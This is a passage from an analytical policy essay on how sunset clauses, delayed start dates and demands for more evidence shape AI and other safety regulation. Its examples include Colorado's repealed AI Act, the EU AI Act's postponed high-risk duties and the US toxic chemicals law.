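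The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September and again to 11 December. The extensions to January and September changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and its later post on the September extension.

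Paul, who took over the Homeland Security Committee in 2025, has blocked a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters, now the committee's senior Democrat, called him "the impediment". *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to include a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version includes the extension, but the Senate version does not. Paul loses the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, which may end the standoff.

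The lapse has done less damage than its critics feared. Errol Weiss, security chief of a group that shares threat data among health organisations, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing. But Michael Daniel, who runs a similar alliance of security companies, told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in.

Daniel also thinks the law needs updating for AI, for example to define attacks that use distillation to copy a model. An expiry date should prompt this kind of revision, but Congress has spent more than a year arguing over whether to renew the old text. The Great American AI Act draft would have extended the law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but that draft has not advanced either.

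### The EU scanning rule that lapsed and came back

In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so that messaging companies could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. It was meant to last until the EU agreed on a permanent law, but negotiations were slow, and in 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026.

The Commission then proposed extending the exemption for two more years. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. National governments wanted the Commission's version unchanged, and talks collapsed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 to 228, and the exemption expired.

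The governments sent the text back for a second reading, in which Parliament accepts the governments' text unless an absolute majority of all its members votes to reject it. In July, 314 members voted to reject it, short of the 360 needed, and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) points out that more than 100 members were absent from the session, the last before the summer, and that each absence in effect counted for the text. EDRi is a digital rights group that campaigned against the rule.

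More members voted against the governments' text than for it both times. The exemption ended in March and returned in July, in each case through inaction. Opponents still won something, because the governments accepted Parliament's exclusion of encrypted messages. The new exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

Whether the lapse harmed safety depends on which danger one worries about more. Child protection groups lost a tool for finding abuse, while privacy groups saw the end of mass scanning of private messages. Each side can reasonably argue that the default should favour it.

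### Expiry dates in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required licensed professionals, such as doctors, to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to say so if asked. It also stopped companies from blaming AI for breaches of consumer law. The Act created a state office to study the technology, with the power to offer companies temporary relief from some rules.

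In 2025 Utah's legislature moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027. A separate bill in the same session narrowed the disclosure duties, requiring professionals to disclose AI use only in high-risk interactions. Legislators also passed rules for mental-health chatbots, a subject the new office had studied. This is the closest any AI law has come to the process Gersen recommends, in which legislators pass a short first version, learn from it and then revise it. It is an easy test, though, because one party holds large majorities in both chambers and the original duties were light, so few people had much reason to block renewal.

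Some federal AI bills have expiry dates too. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. If Congress passed both, continuing the testing would require a new law, which would probably need 60 Senate votes again, while a company could renew its waiver by applying to officials.

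### Sunsets that help regulators

An expiry date favours regulation when it applies to a limit on regulation, such as the three-year preemption clause in the June 2026 draft. Cure periods, which let violators avoid a penalty by fixing a breach in time, can also expire. Until the end of 2024, Connecticut's privacy law guaranteed companies 60 days to fix violations. After that, the attorney general could decide whether to offer a cure period. Colorado's new AI law also has a cure period that expires, while Virginia's privacy law has a 30-day cure period with no end date.

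Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014) suggest that temporary laws can also be used to change habits. People who resist a smoking ban or a seat-belt law may come to prefer it once they have lived with it. A temporary law is easier to pass, and the habit may outlast it. This probably won't work for AI developers' safety testing, because testing costs money every time and a competitor can skip it.

### Expiry or review for fast-changing AI

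AI changes so quickly that any law written now will contain mistakes. California's compute threshold and its definition of a safety incident already leave gaps. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit the law, which they might otherwise neglect for decades.

A sunset clause's expiry date does not move if the danger grows. A testing law that ended in 2033 could lapse just as models became far more capable, and companies would by then have more money to spend on opposing its renewal. Renewal would be easy soon after an accident but harder after a quiet year, even if the law had kept that year quiet. A law can also lapse when almost everyone wants to keep it, as happened with chemical security. For core duties such as testing and incident reporting, the risk of a lapse seems greater than the risk of keeping an outdated rule for a few years, since a legislature can amend the rule.

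A review clause requires someone to study the law by a set date but leaves it in force. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to reassess the lists of banned and high-risk uses regularly, and to report on the whole law every few years. California's SB 53 similarly requires an annual review of its definitions. But legislators can ignore the findings, and the Mercatus study's weak results for review without expiry suggest that they often do.

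The AI Act also contains a compromise between review and expiry. The Commission's power to update parts of the law, including the 10^25 compute threshold, lasts five years from August 2024. Nine months before the period ends, the Commission must report on how it has used the power. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless opponents win a vote in the Parliament or the Council to stop it.

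Where legislators insist on a real expiry date, they can give both sides a reason to renew, which in Oh's terms means making the fallback unattractive to the people who might block renewal. A federal AI law could end its safety duties and its preemption of state laws on the same day. Developers would then have a reason to support renewal, because a lapse would expose them to whatever laws the states had passed. The date should also fall at the end of the federal budget year, so that a short extension can go into a funding bill if talks run late.

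## Postponed start dates

Legislatures usually set a law's start date months or years after it is signed, so that companies can prepare and officials can write rules. Opponents can use that time to win a delay, an amendment or a repeal, and they are often in a stronger position than when the bill was pending. By then, reporters and many of the bill's supporters have turned to other subjects, while the companies that must comply have lawyers studying the text and can estimate its costs. Asking for a delay also sounds more reasonable than opposing the law outright.

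Repeal is easier before a law starts because nobody has benefited from it yet. If voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, as Weaver argued, legislators risk more blame for ending a protection that people already use. Companies also have a reason to seek repeal early, since it saves them less once they have paid for new systems and staff.

### Cigarette warnings and menthol

In June 2009 Congress required cigarette packs to carry large colour images of the harms of smoking. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) two years to issue the rule, which would take effect 15 months later. The FDA published the images in June 2011. Five tobacco companies sued that August, and courts blocked the rule on free-speech grounds before it took effect. The agency did not issue a new rule until March 2020, after health groups had won a court order over its delay.

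Tobacco companies then sued in Texas, where a judge moved the new start date several times before striking down the rule in December 2022. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2024, but the Texas court blocked the rule again in January 2025. More than fifteen years after Congress acted, packs still carried text warnings from the 1980s. Judges disagreed about the free-speech claim, so the companies had a serious argument, but each round of litigation also delayed the image warnings by years, whatever the final ruling.

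The 2009 law also banned most flavours in cigarettes but left menthol to the FDA, which proposed a ban in spring 2022. The agency sent the final text to the White House for review in October 2023. In April 2024, the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, said the rule needed "significantly more time", and news reports linked the pause to that year's presidential election. Some Black leaders feared that police would use a ban as a reason to stop Black smokers, while the NAACP supported it because cigarette companies had long marketed menthols to Black Americans. The tobacco company Reynolds had funded some of the groups that opposed the ban. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in January 2025, without a vote by legislators.

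### Colorado's AI law and its first two start dates

Colorado's SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or similar opportunities. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

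Colorado's legislature passed the bill on the last day of its 2024 session, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May while publicly calling for changes. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that he signed "with reservations", objected to the bill's "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. The start date was 1 February 2026, more than 20 months away. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he wanted industry leaders and others to use the time to "fine tune the provisions".

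A task force failed to agree on changes to Colorado's AI law. In late April 2025 Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main sponsor, introduced a rewrite, but he dropped it about a week later for lack of agreement. On 6 May, a day before the session ended, some House members tried to attach a delay to an unrelated bill. Colorado requires a chamber to vote on a bill on two separate days, so the House had to hold the first vote by midnight. Supporters of the AI law, including its House sponsor Brianna Titone, kept talking until too little time remained for that vote. In this case running out the clock preserved a safety law, though the tactic usually helps opponents of regulation.

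That August, Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, interviewed two Colorado Sun reporters who covered it. One, Taylor Dolven, counted 127 groups that had paid lobbyists to influence legislators. The other, Jesse Paul, said the groups all wanted different things.

Rodriguez's new bill, SB 4, would have cut some reporting duties but changed the rules on liability. The argument was partly over *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect full damages from any company at fault. A rival bill, HB 1008, would have removed most of the 2024 duties and relied on existing consumer and discrimination law. Late one Sunday, consumer groups, unions and smaller technology companies reached a tentative deal on SB 4. Large technology companies complained that they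 had been left out, and the deal quickly collapsed.

By then, the companies that had spent a year objecting to the 2024 law preferred it to SB 4, as long as its start date was postponed. Dolven heard repeatedly that they now wanted only a delay. Rodriguez gave in, telling his fellow senators that no version could satisfy all sides. The legislature cut SB 4 down to one change, postponing the 2024 law's start date to 30 June 2026.

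The five-month delay mattered because it moved the law's start date from near the beginning of Colorado's regular session, which runs from January to May, to after its end. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued at the time that this gave the industry another session to weaken or repeal the law. The legislature repealed it in that session.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

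A work group that Polis had set up proposed a replacement in March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes a draft based on notices and record-keeping, like the law that eventually passed. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law as unconstitutional. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, xAI describes AI systems as instruments of "enlightenment and free expression".

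On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its move followed the executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge such laws.

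Three days later, the court granted a joint request from xAI and the state to suspend enforcement (Gibson, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026). The order covers the 2024 law and any law that replaced it in the same session (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a longer block.

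Rodriguez and others introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 law never took effect.

### What changed between the two laws

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output that helps to make a decision and could alter the outcome | Output that is more than a minor factor and does affect the outcome |
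| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | Existing discrimination law only |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and after major changes to a system | None |
| Rights after a refusal | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation, correction of data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Liability | No special rule for dividing fault | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
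| Cure period | None guaranteed, but companies that found and fixed problems had a defence | 60 days if a cure is possible, ending in 2030 |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The trigger changed by only a few words. Suppose a loan officer sees a low software score, refuses the loan and says she would have refused it anyway. Under the 2024 wording, the score counted because it *could* have changed her decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, it counts only if it affected the outcome, which is harder for an applicant or an official to prove.

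Dropping the impact assessments mattered more. The 2024 law would have required landlords who use tenant-screening software to check it for discrimination every year. The new law instead requires them to post a notice, explain a refusal within 30 days and let the applicant correct wrong data. This can help an applicant find a mistake in her own file, but it doesn't show her whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) also lists the duty of care and the risk-management programme among the requirements dropped.

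Under the liability section, a developer is liable in a discrimination suit only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, and only for its own share of the fault. But a contract can no longer make a deployer pay for the developer's discrimination. Small employers and landlords gain most from that rule because they rarely get to negotiate software contracts. The new law also covers organisations of every size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

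Under both laws, only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 40 per cent of one full-time employee's time.

### Lobbying, federal pressure or a flawed law?

Industry pressure explains much of the delay. Polis had made his fortune in technology, and companies kept asking for more time until the legislature gave it to them. They preferred a plain delay to SB 4, which is the best evidence that they valued the extra time for itself. But they said so openly, and no internal documents have surfaced that show a longer plan. The number of lobbyists is weak evidence because their clients disagreed with one another.

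Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to federal and industry opposition. But the work group released its draft before xAI sued and well before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, which counts against federal pressure as the main cause. The approaching end of the session and the old law's 30 June start date could also explain the bill's speed. The lawsuit may still have made it harder for supporters to insist on impact assessments, because the Justice Department's argument made them legally riskier.

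The law also had real problems. Rodriguez sponsored two bills to cut it back before he sponsored its replacement. Weiser opposed the federal attempt to block state AI laws but disliked how Colorado had written its own. According to Dolven, Rodriguez did not seem to know how widely state agencies used AI. Paul thought technology companies had a fair complaint about being left out of the drafting in 2024.

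These defects justified amending the law, but not necessarily removing the impact assessments. Companies said the assessments would cost too much and critics of the industry disagreed, but the law never took effect, so neither claim was tested. The long delay probably affected the result more than any single argument did. If the law had taken effect in January 2025, companies would have had a year of experience with it by 2026, and any cuts would have removed protections already in force.

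### More requests for delay in late 2026

The new law requires Weiser to write rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. His office published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed in October, and business groups again asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for duties to begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules, or at least in stages. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about the tight schedule.

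Weiser's office kept the date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind the office and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. He is right, and the promise is also a problem for consumers, because an informal grace period has no end date.

The October draft would also restore some of the trigger's reach. It presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome matched it, though the company could offer evidence to the contrary. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules instead.

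On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still listed 1 January 2027 as the start date, but the court order may delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the deadline for xAI's new request from the signing of SB 26-189, which gave 11 June, while Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* counts it from a step by the attorney general. If the order is still in force on 1 January and the court has not ruled, companies will owe their new duties but the state will be unable to penalise breaches.

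### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The largest group covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that companies and public bodies use in hiring, lending, education and policing. Providers must manage risks, keep records, and test the systems for accuracy before selling them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

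In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but that November the Commission proposed one in a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the proposal tied the start of the duties for high-risk AI systems to the availability of technical standards, with a delay of up to 16 months for the main group of systems.

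Standards are detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The bodies were supposed to finish in 2025 but fell behind, and the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement of the requirements to these delays, saying that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

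The Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start and set fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists them as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Council approved the text on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the duties were originally due to start.

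Digital rights groups replied that the AI Act does not need the standards to work. Standards give companies an easier way to show compliance, but the duties are in the law itself, and a company can meet them by other means. The groups also objected that a delay rewards companies that did not prepare, and that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will wait longer for protection. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The delay therefore gives sellers another 16 months to bring stand-alone systems to market under that exemption.

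The missing standards were a problem, particularly for small companies that cannot afford to work out compliance alone. But the Commission had asked for the standards and was responsible for the guidance, so its own lateness became a reason to postpone the law. Under the Commission's original proposal, the date when the industry had to comply would have depended partly on how quickly the standards were written, and many of the experts who write them work for companies or consultancies.

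The same regulation also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The postponement was made openly and members voted on it, unlike the decision to let the American menthol rule wait.

### Ways to protect a start date

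**Short gaps.** Opponents have less time to organise if a law starts soon after it is signed. New York's governor signed a law on children's use of chatbots in late October 2026, and it starts on 1 January 2027. LaCasse calls this a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Courts may also count a company's delay in suing against it. xAI sued to stop a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images almost three months after the governor signed it and days before it started. The judge refused to block the law, partly because of that delay (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). In Colorado, xAI waited nearly 23 months to sue, and the state agreed to suspend enforcement within 18 days.

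A short gap between signing and start date suits a ban better than a set of new procedures. A company can switch off an image tool in a day, but it may need months to build a system that explains loan refusals. For slower duties, legislators can at least set the start date before the next regular session. Colorado's 2024 law had one regular session before its first start date and another before its second. SB 26-189 has none, because it starts on 1 January, before the legislature's next regular session.

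**Staged duties.** If some duties start early, a delay can only affect the rest. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since that August, so the Digital Omnibus could not postpone their start. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. But legislators tend to put the most demanding duties last, which gives opponents the most time to attack them. In Colorado, Crenshaw has asked for stages that start with the highest-impact duties, such as human review. Legislators could adopt that order without the extra year he also wants.

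**Dates that do not depend on later rules.** The text of SB 26-189 sets a start date of 1 January 2027, so the duties in the statute apply even if Weiser's rules are late, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami, and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), describe the start as conditional on his finishing them. Congress used both approaches in the 2009 tobacco law. It wrote the new text warnings for smokeless tobacco into the law, and they appeared on packs in 2010. For cigarettes, it left the images to a later FDA rule, and companies could sue over each version. Drafting does not explain all of the difference, because images raise harder free-speech questions than text. Still, Congress could have ordered new text warnings for cigarettes on a fixed date and added the images when a rule survived in court.

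## Demands for more proof and more study

A law that takes effect on time may still achieve little if the regulator has to prove more than it can find out. Opponents of a safety rule can ask legislators to write a high standard of proof into it, or to postpone it while a commission studies the problem. Both requests sound responsible, and legislators can agree to either without voting against safety. The requests are sometimes justified, because a regulator working from poor evidence can ban useful products and overlook dangerous ones.

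### The burden of proof in the 1976 chemicals law

Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971. Industry and environmental groups both opposed it, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, and it stalled until 1976, when Congress agreed to a set of compromises as it was adjourning in an election year. The law let the EPA order safety tests and restrict or ban industrial chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, shows how much the agency had to establish first:

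1. **Chemicals already on sale stayed on sale.** There were about 62,000 when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. The law set no deadline for reviewing them and did not make companies show that they were safe.
2. **Testing required findings.** Before it could make a company test a chemical, the EPA had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it.
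3. **Testing also required a formal rule.** Each one took between two and ten years.
4. **Restrictions had to be the "least burdensome" that gave adequate protection.** If a warning label was enough, the EPA could not ban the chemical. It also had to weigh the chemical's benefits, its substitutes and the cost to the economy.
5. **Courts had to strike down a restriction that lacked "substantial evidence".** This is a stricter test than the one courts apply to most federal rules.

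The EPA often needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would show whether a chemical was dangerous. By 2009 it had required tests on only about 200 chemicals. Companies had little reason to test new chemicals voluntarily, because a test could take more than a year and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. About 85 per cent of the notices they filed for new chemicals contained no health or safety test data.

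By 1990, the EPA had used its power to restrict existing chemicals on only five chemicals or classes of chemicals. It restricted no others under that power before Congress changed the law in 2016.

### The asbestos ruling

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other diseases. It reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe. In 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. The agency estimated that this would save 202 lives, or 148 if the benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

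Asbestos companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had not worked out the effects of milder measures because it believed any remaining exposure would still be dangerous. The judges ruled that the agency should have started with the least burdensome option in the law and compared costs and benefits at each step up. The law listed seven kinds of measure, so a rule on 20 products could have needed 140 comparisons.

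Some of the court's criticisms were reasonable. For certain products, the EPA had based most of its estimated benefits on exposure data from similar products, and it did not disclose this until the hearings were over. The cost per life saved also varied widely between products, which the average did not show. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost at least $43 million per life saved. A better-prepared rule might have survived, at least for the products with the strongest case for a ban.

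The EPA did not try again for decades, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a dead letter. But the ruling cannot fully explain this, because the EPA had restricted only five chemicals or chemical classes in the law's first 14 years. The compromises of 1976 also look like ordinary bargaining, and they do not show that anyone designed the law to be unusable.

### What the 2016 reform changed

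In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now considers cost only when it chooses a restriction, not when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. It can order tests without writing a rule first, has deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals, and must reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale. In return, industry got limits on state chemical rules.

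In March 2024, the EPA published a rule on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, according to GAO. The agency had first announced that it might act 45 years earlier. Proof was no longer the only obstacle. GAO had found in 2023 that poor workforce planning contributed to missed review deadlines.

The reform kept the substantial-evidence test. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 limits on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed workers. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found too little evidence for the rule and said the EPA could not dismiss information in its own record without a robust justification. But the judges also called the analysis "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it failed the ordinary test for federal rules, so the limits might have failed even if Congress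 had dropped the stricter test in 2016.

Congress may change the law again when it renews the EPA's fees. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners have urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

### The Data Quality Act

In December 2000 Congress put the Data Quality Act, a provision of a few paragraphs, into a large spending bill. Unlike the chemicals law, which set a standard of proof for one agency, it affected the science used by all of them. It requires agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish, and lets anyone file a complaint asking for a correction.

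The Act has documented industry origins. *Legislating "sound science"*, by Baba, Cook and colleagues (2005), describes a campaign that the cigarette maker Philip Morris began in the late 1990s to dispute the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The company wanted laws giving it access to researchers' confidential data so it could reanalyse the data by standards industry had written. It formed coalitions with other companies, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted language for the laws.

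Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official, wrote the Data Quality Act. He later said there was "no doubt that we were funded by industry", according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act*. The newsletter TipSheet reported that Philip Morris alone paid him about $65,000 a month. A company's plan, its draft language and a participant's admission all support the same account, which makes this one of the best-documented quiet tactics outside preemption.

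Correcting official errors is a sound idea, and health groups can file complaints too. However, UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) includes the objection that the Act covers government-sponsored research but not industry-funded research. A health group therefore cannot use the Act to challenge a study that a company publishes itself.

In 2002 Tozzi's organisation and farm groups used the Act to challenge the EPA's discussion of whether the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones. The following year the agency said in its assessment that it could not regulate on that basis until it had an accepted test. The Act is weaker in court. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the salt industry, ruling that the Act gives nobody a legal right to correct information. Agencies therefore usually have the last word on complaints, although answering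 them takes staff time.

A 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs agencies to base decisions on reproducible and transparent science. These are good standards for most research, but evidence about AI may not always meet them. Researchers cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn, and they may never see the data behind a company's own tests.

### Task forces in place of rules

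A legislator who wants to stop a bill can propose studying its subject, as Rand Paul did when he blocked the "kill switch" bill in September 2026. An amendment can have the same effect by replacing a bill's requirements with a task force while keeping its title and number.

In an early AI example, New York City council member James Vacca proposed in 2017 that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to police residents, impose penalties or allocate services. Officials and technology companies objected on grounds of security and practicality, and the council created a task force instead. The task force reported in 2019, after some members had complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems they were supposed to study. Since 2022 a separate city law has required agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, which achieves part of what Vacca proposed.

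A Washington State bill to regulate government use of automated decision systems failed in 2021. The legislature created a work group through the state budget, and it reported that December. Later versions of the bill also failed.

In California, a study led to a law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued for rules based on empirical evidence and announced that a group of experts would advise the state. The group reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. The study delayed legislation by a year, and SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The study may not have caused that difference, since Newsom might have insisted on a weaker law anyway.

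Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. Their subjects included studies and commissions, so the number passed overstates how much states regulated AI. The count also doesn't show how many of the studies began as proposals for binding rules.

### Do AI committees lead to consumer protection laws?

If AI committees usually led to safety laws, supporters of a bill would have less reason to fear a study. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) states that such committees do, but it misreports its source, an earlier paper that did not find states with AI committees more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

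*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether factors such as unemployment, inflation, party control and the ideology of the legislature predict which states adopted AI laws. Whether a state had an AI committee is not among the factors. The paper also examines how individual legislators voted on 32 final roll calls between 2019 and 2022, and records whether each legislator sat on the committee with jurisdiction over the bill. Legislators who did were more likely to vote for consumer protection bills.

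That result concerns votes by members of ordinary legislative committees, such as a judiciary committee, and provides no evidence about study commissions. It is also weak evidence about why bills pass, because the data include only bills that reached a final vote. If a committee's members disliked a bill and kept it from a final vote, the data would not show their opposition.

Some of the laws that Parinandi and colleagues discuss create study commissions, including ones in Alabama and Illinois. A simple comparison of states with and without committees would also have problems, because states that care about AI are likely to both create committees and pass laws. Utah's AI office studied mental-health chatbots before legislators regulated them, so a study can help, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

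Migineishvili and colleagues identified AI committees in 31 states, of which 18 had published a report. The reports covered AI's benefits more than its risks, which they often discussed only superficially. Some of the other 13 committees may still have been working, so the missing reports do not prove that those studies were a way to stall.

The choice of witnesses can also affect what legislators learn. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. However, one hearing was for company insiders, including former employees who criticised their old employers.

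### Rules that produce the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. It distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, such as a duty to register a model or report an accident. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argues that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

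The paper's argument depends on the claim that existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. A technology can also look safe for years before its first disaster. The paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them and the United States had one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added several at the state level, including incident reports and whistleblower protections.

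The history of the chemicals law supports them. The EPA lacked evidence largely because it could not easily make companies produce any, and its voluntary programme left more than 200 widely used chemicals without even basic test data. The EPA's 2023 PFAS reporting rule has faced a similar delay. *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic bill to stop another postponement of the deadline. Susan Collins was the only Republican who supported the bill. Although the Senate voted openly, the EPA will still have to wait longer for the data.

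Casper and colleagues are less convincing about their opponents. One article they criticize, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, was written by 17 researchers, and they point out that five of the 17 had industry ties it did not disclose. Readers should know this, but it does not make the article's argument wrong. The 17 researchers also asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which is close to Casper and colleagues' view of substantive rules. The two groups disagree mainly over how to classify expensive requirements such as mandatory outside testing. Casper and colleagues treat these as process rules with little downside, but an audit costs far more than a registration form.

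*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This gives some reason to doubt that industry controls the evidence, but the study counted only what commenters cited, so it would miss test results that a company kept private.

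### The cost of acting too early

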